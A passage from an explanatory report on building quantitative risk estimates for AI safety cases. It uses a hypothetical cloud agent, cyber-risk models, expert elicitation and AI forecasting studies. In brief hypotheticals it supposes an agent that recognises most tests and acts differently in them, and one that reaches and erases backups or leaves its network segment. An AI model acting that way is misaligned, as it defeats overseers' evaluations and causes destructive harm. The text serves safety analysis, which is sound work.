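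No amount of driving will support a claim that the cars are safer than the engineers' goal, because the assessor's stated belief gives no information about lower rates. Zhao and colleagues see this as a strength. They also warn that the worst prior depends on the question. An assessor who estimates the expected failure rate using the prior that was worst for a 95% confidence claim will get an answer that is too optimistic.

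The method becomes much stricter once someone dies. The assessor in the example also assumes that no car can do better than one death in 10¹⁵ miles, since tyres and engines sometimes fail however good the software is. This floor doesn't affect the calculation above, but after a death the worst prior puts the 90% at the floor instead of at the goal, because a death is least likely at that rate. To support a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, the company would need 3.9 billion miles. If it had treated all rates as equally likely, it would need only 1.15 billion.

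Changing the floor to one death in 10¹² miles would reduce the 3.9 billion to about 2.2 billion. So even this method can depend heavily on the floor, which nobody has good evidence for.

### Where the prior comes from

The 90% in this example saves the company about 200 million miles of driving, so it needs good evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest using simulations, verification of the car's safety subsystems, and the share of similar earlier systems that were as good as their designers had hoped.

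That last source of evidence is weaker than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all n of its previous uses. For an observer who started with no opinion, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which reaches 90% only after eight earlier systems have all succeeded. Confirming that even one of those systems had met the goal of 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles would require about 27 billion miles without a death.

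A more promising source of confidence is a simple backup that does not rely on machine learning, such as a separate system that brings the car safely to a stop. Engineers can analyse such a system in detail, and they have long experience of similar ones. For the cloud agent, the hard cap on its daily changes would serve as the backup. Engineers could gain confidence in the cap by reading a short program, without having to rely on observed behaviour as they would for the agent.

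### The US launch rule

Rocket regulators need a prior every time a company flies a new design. A US regulation, 14 CFR 450.131, requires a launch operator to estimate the probability that its vehicle fails. For a vehicle with fewer than two flights, the estimate must account for the outcomes of all previous flights of vehicles "developed and launched or reentered in similar circumstances". After two flights, the estimate must account for the vehicle's own flight record.

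The Federal Aviation Administration's draft guidance, *Probability of Failure Analysis*, says operators should judge how similar vehicles are by comparing their designs, the rigour of the reliability work, and the organisations that built them, including their safety culture and experience. Companies with the motto "fail fast, fail forward" have had more failures on early flights than those following the traditional approach of US government programmes, so one group's flights are weaker evidence about the other group's rockets. An earlier flight can count as anything from zero to one flight, depending on how similar the vehicle was.

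The vehicles used for comparison can differ between phases of one flight. For a winged spacecraft returning to Earth, an operator might include records of wingless capsules for the violent early part of re-entry but exclude them for the glide. The FAA also suggests testing whether a criterion for choosing comparable vehicles makes a statistically significant difference to failure rates, which discourages operators from inventing a distinction just to exclude a bad record.

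The guidance lets operators build an estimate from component failure rates only if the result is consistent with the historical record. This is sensible because a vehicle is typically far less reliable than its designers intended until the design is very mature, as NASA learned with the Space Shuttle.

This approach suits rockets partly because they fail often. Under one definition the guidance cites, a developer is experienced once it has produced a vehicle that fails on no more than a third of its flights. At failure rates that high, a few dozen earlier launches are informative. Estimating a risk of 1 in 10,000 this way would require a class with tens of thousands of members.

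Public safety also doesn't depend on the rocket working, because operators can clear people from the area below and some flights must carry a safety system that can end the flight. US federal regulations (eCFR) require this system to have a design reliability of 0.999 with 95% confidence. Showing that by testing alone would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, far fewer than airliners would need. The regulation also relies on design and analysis.

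### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is a set of earlier systems or events similar enough to a new system to provide a starting estimate of its failure rate. Every new system belongs to many such classes, and their failure rates can differ widely. Philosophers and statisticians call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem.

Suppose the cloud agent's developer finds three sets of records:

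| Reference class | Changes | Harmful company-wide changes | Implied number per year for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All automated tools | 20 million | 10 | 0.05 |
| Human engineers doing similar work | 400,000 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Other AI agents | 3,000 | 0 | Anything up to 100 |

The last column assumes 100,000 changes a year, and the figure of 100 comes from the rule of three. Only the first class supports the developer's assumption of 1 in 20 per year, and it is the least similar to the agent because most automated tools follow fixed scripts. The most similar class is too small to show much. The developer could make a reasonable-sounding case for any of the three, and the results differ by a factor of up to 2,000.

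Narrowing the class usually makes its members more similar but leaves less data. Littlewood and Strigini describe two separate errors. The sample may not reflect the class, and the new system may not belong to the class. More data reduces only the first error. For software, they found no accepted measure of similarity. They ask how similar, if at all, building an automatic landing system is to building a system that turns the pilot's movements into electronic signals.

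For rockets, the FAA treats a new type of propulsion as a reason to discount old flights, and a refined guidance algorithm as generally too minor to matter. AI developers don't have even a rough list like this for deciding whether a new training run, a longer memory or an extra tool makes an agent a different kind of system. Until they do, a developer should report the failure rate estimates from several plausible reference classes and explain why it prefers one.

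### No worse than the old system

Some developers avoid needing an absolute failure rate by claiming that a new system is no riskier than the one it replaces. This claim is attractive when nobody measured the old system's safety, or when there is no agreed right answer to test against.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a government pilot in which AI helps evaluate tenders, the bids suppliers submit for contracts. Two people normally score each bid independently, but in the pilot a system based on OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of them. Its developers did not train it on past decisions, because copying those would have made it look more consistent with human reviewers than its own reasoning justified.

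Lee and colleagues compared the two arrangements on 200 synthetic tenders. The inconsistency rate was 2.8% for a person and the AI, and 3.0% for two people. The researchers conclude that the new process is no worse than the old one, that its inconsistency is below a preset limit of 5%, and that the government can safely adopt it.

The sample is too small to support that conclusion. In 200 cases, the gap between 2.8% and 3.0% is less than half a case. If tenders are independent and each is either consistent or inconsistent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from the AI arrangement being about 3.5 percentage points better to 3.1 points worse. The AI arrangement could therefore be twice as inconsistent as the human one. Ruling out a rise of half a percentage point would probably take around 14,000 tenders for each arrangement.

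The 5% limit would not catch a rise in inconsistency from 3.0% to 4.9%. Agreement is also a poor measure of correctness. A person and an AI model can both prefer the wrong supplier, and they will do so more often if the same polished writing impresses them both.

The developer could compare the cloud agent with the engineers who make the changes today by giving both the same requests and counting ordinary mistakes, which are common enough to measure. It couldn't compare rates of billion-dollar outages this way, because neither the agent nor the engineers would have caused one. Small mistakes might also be a bad guide to rare large ones, since the agent could make fewer typing errors than the engineers and still be more likely to switch off a safety check.

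Even if the agent is as reliable as a person on each change, the company should expect ten times as many outages if the agent makes ten times as many changes. Risk can also build up across versions. If each new version is compared only with the last, and can be up to 10% worse because nobody can measure a smaller difference, the risk after ten versions could be 2.6 times the original even though every version passed. Comparing each version with the original system as well would reveal the increase.

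### Assumptions that AI systems break

The rule of three assumes that the tests represent real use. Suppose 1% of the cloud agent's real requests are of a kind that the tests left out, and the agent makes a harmful change in 1 in 1,000 of those. Even if it never fails on anything else, it will make one harmful change a year on average, and the tests will find no failures however many the developer runs. Drawing tests at random from a log of real requests would help until staff start giving the agent new kinds of work, but not against attackers, who look for rare inputs that cause failures and then use them repeatedly.

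Trials must also be independent. AI developers often produce large test sets by writing variations on a smaller number of tasks. If the 300,000 trials are 1,000 variations on each of 300 tasks, and the agent always passes or fails all variations of a task together, the developer has only 300 independent trials. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 1 in 100, not 1 in 100,000.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies conservative Bayesian inference to this problem. Surprisingly, confidence can grow towards certainty when a few early failures are followed by a long run without any. If trials tended to fail together, we would expect more failures to follow the early ones, so the clean run is evidence against strong correlation. Consecutive failures reduce confidence more than scattered ones, and the assessor then needs more testing to recover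 it.

The system must also stay the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires tests supporting a reliability claim to use the same version of the software. This is hard to guarantee for an AI product built on another company's model because, as Lee and colleagues note, the supplier may update the model and the product's owner has no control over this.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how much more testing is needed when an assessor doubts, even slightly, that an update is as safe as the previous version. Suppose the first version of the self-driving car has completed its 69 million failure-free miles. If the assessor is certain that the second version is at least as safe, the second version needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million more failure-free miles, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million. The last figure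 is larger than the original 69 million because the assessor's strong prior belief was about the first version, and the assessor believes only that the second is probably no worse.

A confidence of 99% would be hard to defend for a retrained language model. Training that improves one behaviour can unintentionally change others, and the developer may not know which ones to check.

Finally, the agent must behave in tests as it does in use. Suppose it recognises 99% of the 300,000 trials as tests, and those trials provide no evidence about how it behaves in use. The other 3,000 support a limit of only 1 in 1,000, or 100 harmful changes a year. The developer usually won't know which trials the agent recognised, or even how many.

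Estimating the failure rate from a clean record in real use avoids this problem but assumes that the rate stays constant. An ordinary fault could occur on any day, so each month without one is some evidence that it is rare. But an agent that would misuse the power to delete backups can't do so until it has that power, so several years of good behaviour without it would be little evidence of how the agent would use it.

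## Building a risk estimate from a causal model

A causal risk model is a chain of events from a hazard to a harm, with a number for each step. If people can observe most of the steps, multiplying the numbers gives an estimate for an event that nobody has seen. For example, the cloud agent has never caused a billion-dollar outage, so its developer can't count such outages. But one would have to start with a harmful change, and the developer can count harmful changes, or plant some and see how many get past the checks.

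Engineers usually draw these chains as trees. A fault tree starts with the unwanted event and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. It has AND gates where all the causes must occur and OR gates where one is enough. An event tree starts with an initial fault, such as one bad change by the agent, and works forwards, branching wherever a safeguard could work or fail.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, by the research organisation SaferAI, recounts that the nuclear industry had previously argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. In 1966 experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach the barriers, so regulators had to argue that severe accidents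 were improbable enough, which required numerical estimates. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected the study's findings in 1979. But the study had also traced much of the risk to seemingly minor events, and the Three Mile Island accident developed from such events that same year, which suggests that the trees were useful for finding weak spots even though the risk totals were disputed.

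### Two harmful changes a year

The developer's earlier calculation started from harmful company-wide changes. Suppose the agent's workload has since doubled to 200,000 changes a year, and the developer now starts from harmful changes of any size.

| Step | Value | Expected number per year | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent makes a change | – | 200,000 | Server logs |
| The change is harmful | 1 in 100,000 | 2 | Tests and incident records |
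| The automatic checks miss it | 1% | 0.02 | Trials with planted changes |
| It spreads into a billion-dollar outage | 0.5% | 0.0001 | Simulations and expert judgement |

The estimated risk is 1 in 10,000 a year. The developer claimed a risk below 1 in 10,000, so the estimate leaves no margin for error.

The evidence gets weaker further down the table. The company should see about two harmful changes a year, so it can check that figure within a few years. The checks should miss one only about every 50 years, so the company has to plant harmful changes to test them. For the last step, by the rule of three, it would take 600 simulated cases without a billion-dollar outage to support an upper limit of 0.5%. The simulations would also have to reproduce the recovery realistically, including which servers the undo tool runs on.

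The 1% is easy to get wrong. If engineers wrote the planted changes, the trial measured how often the checks miss engineers' mistakes. The chain needs the share they miss among the agent's own mistakes, which could be much higher if the checker uses the same language model. Suppose the checks share the agent's blind spots and miss 10%. The calculation is then

200,000 × 0.00001 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.001,

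or 1 in 1,000 a year. The risk is ten times the limit because one number was wrong, and the other three could all be correct.

### SaferAI's six steps

AI developers mostly measure what their models can do. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output, because harm also depends on who attacks, which target they choose and how they attack it. They want risk models to supply evidence for safety cases and warn that a safety case can't replace a risk model.

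Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out SaferAI's method, which has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. For cyberattacks, the researchers sorted the possibilities by attacker, target and type of attack. This gave 560 combinations, and they kept a small set that seemed realistic and likely to get worse with AI.
2. Break each scenario into parameters. For deliberate attacks these are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. The success probability is itself a chain of steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it.
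3. Estimate a baseline, meaning the value of each parameter when attackers get no real help from AI. The evidence comes from past incidents, crime statistics and expert review.
4. Pick an indicator for each parameter. So far the researchers have used benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Map the indicator to the parameter. Experts estimate what the parameter would be if attackers had an AI model that could solve every benchmark task up to a given difficulty. The rise above the baseline is called uplift.
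6. Combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each parameter from the range the experts gave, calculates the yearly damage and repeats this many times. The output is a spread of possible totals instead of a single figure.

The researchers also tested one of their expert reviewers by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities he was due to check, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the other nine were right.

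### Nine kinds of cyberattack

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. They measured risk as expected yearly damage in dollars and compared a world without useful AI with one in which every attacker in the scenario has full access to the best models of late 2025.

| Attacker | Attack | Estimated risk with late-2025 AI |
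|---|---|---|
| An amateur with up to $1,000 | Phishing to redirect invoice payments | Higher (largest rise) |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Data theft using bought passwords | Higher |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Phishing for passwords to sell | Higher |
| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Flooding a company's servers with traffic | Higher |
| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Ransomware against a small company | Higher |
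| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Ransomware against a large company | Lower |
| A leading state cyber unit | Sabotage of a mid-size electricity supplier | Higher |
| A leading state cyber unit | Sabotage of a very large electricity supplier | Higher |
| A top-priority state operation | Espionage against a weapons maker | Lower |

In the small-company ransomware scenario, attackers without AI have an estimated 60% chance of getting in, 50% of running their code, 70% of gaining higher privileges, 65% of moving through the network and 80% of locking the victim's data. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so multiplying them gives the chance of completing all five, about 11%. This leaves out steps that nearly always work. Roughly 30% of victims then pay, so about 3% of attempts earn a ransom. If AI raised each of the five probabilities by a tenth (from 60% to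 66%, for example), the 11% would rise to almost 18%.

The parameter that contributed most to the increase in risk varied by scenario. In some scenarios AI mainly brought in more attackers, while in others it mainly made attacks more successful or more damaging. Extra attempts per attacker were never the largest factor. When the researchers assumed an AI model that could solve every task in their two benchmarks, the estimated risk rose well above the late-2025 level.

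The estimates are very uncertain. Human experts estimated only the small-company ransomware scenario, and language models acting as experts estimated the other eight. Where both gave estimates, the humans' figure for the rise in risk was in some cases more than ten times the language models' figure. The human estimates were also so skewed that the mean lay above the middle half of the simulated values. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, though they think the results can help with setting priorities.

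### Why multiplying best guesses misstates the mean

When experts give a best guess, they tend to report the most likely value, which is often lower than the average. If the checks' most likely miss rate is 1%, the true rate can be at most one percentage point lower, but it could easily be several points higher. The developer needs the average, because their overall probability of an outage is an average over all the values that the uncertain rates might take.

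For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers, SaferAI uses a distribution whose mean is

(a + 4m + b) / 6,

where a is the lowest value, m the most likely and b the highest. The same formula gives a rough answer for the cloud agent. Suppose each of its three uncertain rates could be anything from almost zero to eight times the best guess. The mean of each is then (0 + 4m + 8m)/6, or 2m. If the three are independent, the mean risk is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times the product of the best guesses, or 8 in 10,000 a year. The developer could defend every one of its best guesses and still report a risk eight times too low.

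This effect may help explain the two scenarios in which AI appeared to lower the risk. The language models' estimates rested partly on the argument that late-2025 AI tools would hinder highly skilled attackers, which is at least possible. But their ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline. Cutting off the upper end of a range lowers its mean even if the best guess stays the same. In the cloud example, reducing the top of each range from eight times the best guess to twice the best guess would cut the estimated risk from 8 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, even with no new evidence about the agent.

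Monte Carlo simulation avoids the mistake of multiplying best guesses, but it can't correct ranges that are too narrow. Murray and colleagues add that their ranges describe uncertainty about average values, so the method probably understates risks dominated by rare, enormous losses. The developer's claim is about such losses, which Murray and colleagues would model separately.

### When parameters move together

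SaferAI's experts estimate the probability that each step of an attack succeeds, assuming the previous step did, so the steps don't have to be independent. But the method treats the broader parameters as independent. For example, it leaves out the likelihood that more criminals would attempt an attack if more attempts succeeded.

Uncertainty about several parameters can also have a common cause. Suppose the developer doesn't know how good the agent's language model is at computer networking, and the checker uses the same model. If the model is bad at it, the rate of harmful changes and the fraction of them that the checker misses are both 1.8 times their averages. If the model is good at it, both are 0.2 times their averages. If the two cases are equally likely, the mean risk is (1.8² + 0.2²)/2 = 1.64 times what the developer would get by multiplying the averages.

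SaferAI captures some of the correlation between parameters by taking all the values in each simulated run from the same expert, so that one person's generally pessimistic answers stay together. Modelling the correlations directly takes a lot of work. Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters have ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten have 45. Experts would have to estimate the strength of each correlation, and poor estimates could add more uncertainty than they remove. The developer could instead add the common cause, here the agent's understanding of networks, to the model and calculate the risk separately for an agent that understands networks well and one that doesn't.

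### The scenarios nobody modelled

A fault tree can include a "leak" term, a probability reserved for causes that the tree leaves out. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity, but acknowledged that they had not covered every path.

The cloud agent's chain also covers only one path. Suppose the estimate omits a separate 3 in 10,000 chance each year that the agent gains access to the backups and erases them. The total risk is then about 4 in 10,000 a year, and even perfect checks on ordinary changes would only reduce it to 3 in 10,000.

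Experts at the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues concluded that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk. A lower bound can help a developer decide which safeguard to improve first, but a claim that the risk is below a limit requires an upper bound. The lack of an upper bound is the most serious problem with using a causal model in a safety case, and more precise numbers for the known paths won't solve it.

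An entirely new attack may have no usable baseline, even when the path to harm is known. Uplift is usually a multiple of the baseline, which is zero for an attack nobody has tried. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking a uranium-processing plant. Someone would have to estimate from scratch how many would try once they had AI. Murray and colleagues favoured attacks with a history. They consider this reasonable for a forecast of the next 12 months, because new kinds of attack are probably a small share of the total over that period. That argument weakens as the forecast gets longer or AI improves faster.

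In the comments on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, one reader doubted that breaking the problem into steps helps at all. He suggested asking experts directly for the yearly damage, because they would allow for things the chain omits, such as attackers rushing into a profitable crime or defenders spending more after heavy losses. He thought the approach made more sense for nuclear plants, where the modelling does more of the work. (A pump doesn't look for a new way to fail when someone repairs it.)

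The SaferAI team replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a textbook on eliciting probabilities cites three older studies in favour of breaking questions down. Experts who give only a total may also be imagining different scenarios without realising it. The team conceded that combining the answers might lose any accuracy the narrow questions gain, and it hopes to try both approaches. Doing both seems clearly better for a safety case. If the chain gives 1 in 10,000 and experienced engineers estimate the total at 1 in 500, the developer should look for a missing path before trusting either number.

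### From a benchmark score to real damage

SaferAI used two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and described an AI model by the hardest task it could solve, assuming it could also solve all the easier ones.

Real models can fail easy tasks and solve harder ones. In the best BountyBench result Murray and colleagues had, an OpenAI coding agent found five of the 47 flaws, which ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in order of difficulty. They added up these ranks to get 113, then looked for the longest run of tasks, starting with the easiest, whose ranks added up to no more than that. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, plus three much harder tasks that the converted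 result leaves out. Murray and colleagues call the procedure imperfect, and it is hard to say whether it overstates or understates the danger from the agent.

The link between the tasks and the crime is even weaker. Several of the human experts found it hard to infer from hacking tasks whether an AI model would help criminals negotiate a ransom. Some thought a strong model would be more persuasive, while others replied that payment depends mainly on company policy, a disagreement that even a perfect benchmark score wouldn't settle.

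A benchmark is more informative when it measures the step that holds attackers back. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* models self-spreading malware similar to WannaCry and NotPetya, which both broke out in 2017. It identifies the main bottleneck as developing exploits (methods of using a software flaw) that work on widely used programs, give the attacker extensive control and spread without anyone clicking on anything. Testing whether an AI model can help moderately skilled people develop such exploits would reveal more about the risk of a worm than a general hacking score would.

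The developer has the same problem with the cloud agent. A high score on a coding benchmark doesn't show whether 1 in 10,000 changes will be harmful or 1 in 100,000, and the final risk is ten times higher at the first rate than at the second.

### What the 2026 workshop left unresolved

In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues published an account of a workshop with 22 experts working on AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and AI governance. They report that the experts did not agree on whether fault trees, event trees or some other structure suits a given AI risk. There is also no objective test for when a set of scenarios is complete enough. Participants doubted that more detailed models are worth building with the data now available, because extra steps can make a result look more accurate while adding more poorly supported numbers.

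Most current models also assume fixed defences, although attackers and defenders adapt to each other, sometimes during a single attack. The participants generally agreed that people should update a risk model when the evidence changes substantially, such as when a much more capable AI model comes out, and not only on fixed dates. They also worried that the field lacks the staff and money to keep up.

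The baseline is also getting harder to measure. As criminals start using AI for routine work, attacks without it become rare, and investigators often can't tell which attacks involved it. Researchers may eventually find too few unaided attacks in the records and have to recruit people and compare their performance with and without AI.

The participants also did not settle how to validate a model of a catastrophe that has not happened. Such models are normally tested by comparing their results with real damage. Some people consider numerical risk thresholds premature because of gaps like these.

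There was more agreement that the field needs several models instead of one. Two models may disagree about the total damage and still rank the possible safeguards in the same order, which helps someone decide what to fix. But agreement between models is weaker evidence if they all leave out the same causal path, such as one through the backups.

### How insurers price terrorist attacks

Insurers have faced a similar problem with terrorism. Before 11 September 2001, American insurers generally covered it in ordinary commercial policies without charging extra. The attacks that day cost insurers more than $30 billion, and many stopped covering terrorism. Companies that already modelled hurricanes and earthquakes soon began selling terrorism models, which combine a long list of imagined attacks with estimates of the damage and likelihood of each.

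The damage estimates in terrorism risk models have a solid basis, because engineers understand how a blast affects buildings and insurers know the addresses and values of the buildings they cover. The likelihoods come largely from counterterrorism specialists. Some modellers also use game theory to predict how attackers will respond to security, since guarding one building may lead them to attack another. Most AI risk models don't yet include that kind of response.

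Insurers can depend less on the likelihoods by limiting how much they insure in one place. Suppose an insurer covers $400 million of property around a famous landmark, and a truck bomb there would destroy 60% of it, a loss of $240 million. At a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $24,000 a year, and at 1 in 1,000 it is $240,000, so the right premium is very uncertain. But if the insurer cuts its cover in the area to $100 million, the same bomb can't cost it more than $60 million, whatever the probability.

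The American government also carries part of the risk. Under a law first passed in 2002, it pays 80% of insured losses from a large certified attack above each insurer's deductible, up to a yearly cap of $100 billion for the whole programme. A market price for terrorism insurance is therefore not good evidence that anyone can estimate the probability of a major attack.

The cloud agent's developer could also limit the largest possible loss. In the earlier example, a complete shutdown would cost the company $1 billion in under four days. If the agent could reach only the systems behind a fifth of the company's sales, the same loss would take about 18 days, giving engineers much more time to rebuild the systems by hand. The safety case would then depend less on whether 1 in 100,000 changes is harmful and more on whether the agent can get out of its part of the network, which the developer can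 test directly.

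## Numbers from experts and from language models

The cloud agent's causal chain included a 0.5% chance that a harmful change that gets past the checks causes a billion-dollar outage. That figure rested partly on expert judgement, as the hardest step in a chain about a novel system usually does. Researchers have developed careful methods for collecting such judgements, and some now also ask language models for them. The best human and AI forecasters have good records on questions that have since been answered, but hardly any of those questions were about disasters.

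### Anonymous rounds and open discussion

If the company's engineers agree on the 0.5% figure in a meeting, whoever speaks first will probably influence the rest. The Delphi method reduces this influence by keeping answers anonymous. A facilitator sends every expert the same question, collects their estimates and reasons, and sends back a summary without names. The experts then revise their answers, and this repeats until the answers settle or a set number of rounds is over.

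IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a Delphi study of AI risks that ran for three rounds in late 2025. According to *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a post about the study, its 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic outcomes under business as usual above 10%. But a financial loss of $100 billion, less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina, was enough to count as catastrophic. Even with a careful protocol, readers will misinterpret the estimate if they imagine a much worse event than the one the experts were asked about.

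The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) allows open discussion. Each expert first researches the question alone, then gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. The experts then see each other's answers and discuss the differences. Afterwards each makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages these, so the experts don't have to agree.

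The choice of average can matter more than the discussion. Suppose five experts put the yearly risk of the outage at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. The median is 1 in 10,000, which is exactly the developer's limit. The mean is about 1 in 450, and 90% of it comes from the highest estimate. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the mean is the overall probability. Medians are popular because one extreme estimate can't move them much, but a developer who reports only the median may leave out most of the risk.

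### Calibration

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events to which they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Here is an invented record of 200 forecasts:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events expected | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 36 | 30 |
| 70% | 50 | 35 | 33 |
| 30% | 50 | 15 | 16 |
| 10% | 40 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 0.02 | 0 |

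This forecaster is overconfident at 90%, where only 75% of the events happened, and roughly accurate from 10% to 70%. The bottom row is almost uninformative, because even if the true chance of those events were 1%, ten times the stated figure, there would still be an 82% chance that none of the 20 happened.

Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Since 84 of the 200 events happened, someone who said 42% every time would have been perfectly calibrated without showing which events were more likely. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), depends on both calibration and how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Lower scores are better. The forecaster in the table scores 0.175, and the person who always said 42% scores 0.244.

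### Cooke's method

The risk analyst Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. For each question, an expert states a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding. If a well-calibrated expert answers 20 seed questions, about one true answer should fall below the low value, nine between the low value and the median, nine between the median and the high value, and one above the high value.

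The analyst compares the expected shares pᵢ (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%) with the observed shares sᵢ by calculating

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ),

where N is the number of questions. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by bad luck, which the analyst approximates with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. An expert whose answers split 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores about 0.62. An overconfident expert whose ranges are too narrow, so that the split is 5, 5, 5 and 5, scores about 0.00014. A separate information score rewards narrow ranges, and an expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration is below a cutoff. The overconfident expert would have practically no influence on the result, however senior they were.

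For the cloud agent, the analyst could ask seed questions about how long the company's last 20 outages took to repair. These work well for judging estimates of an ordinary outage's length but less well for judging the 0.5% estimate, because someone who knows how long repairs usually take may not know how often an outage becomes a disaster. Questions about past billion-dollar outages would be best, but there have been too few such outages to ask about.

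### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. In a scenario where AI let half of non-experts synthesise influenza, the estimate was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

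Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, reports in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. An expert who gave both median figures, a 0.3% risk overall and a 1.5% risk given the capability, could be consistent only by giving the capability at most a 1 in 5 chance of arriving in time. That expert's 0.3% estimate therefore depended on a mistaken belief about AI progress.

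*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reached similar figures using a simple model, in which AI help raised the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. This agreement is only mild support because the model also used estimates elicited from experts.

A laboratory trial then gave a reason to lower the estimates. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had language models from mid-2025. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the language-model group to complete the three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, and the difference between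 the groups was not statistically significant.

Experts underestimated how well AI would do on a written test, while forecasters overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory. A developer can't correct for both errors by raising every expert's figure.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on tests of AI ability. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records, mostly on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

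Todd's own forecasts were among the more bullish. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although nobody had formally validated the result by late October. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave this a 5% chance of happening that year, according to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026).

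Todd chose which forecasts to score, and some of his own were informal remarks. But the Forecasting Research Institute found the same pattern in a tournament it ran in 2022. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the results AI later achieved on three benchmarks, while domain experts gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate over all 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, which covered AI and other subjects.

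Forecasters did better on the economy. Todd notes that he and most others correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. For a safety case, errors about what models can do are the most worrying. If the cloud agent's score is based on a forecast that no model will be able to get into the backups before 2028, the developer should test for that ability regularly instead of relying on the forecast.

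### Fifty copies of one model

Expert panels are slow and expensive. In an early trial of an alternative, Barrett and colleagues ran a Delphi study in which all 50 experts were copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They gave the copies 40 different roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst, and asked them 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The model's training data ended in October 2023 and the questions dated from December 2023 or later, so it couldn't recall the answers.

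In each round, every copy gave a probability and then saw a summary of the answers. The process stopped when the standard deviation fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was a weighted average that gave more weight to copies that changed their answers less between rounds.

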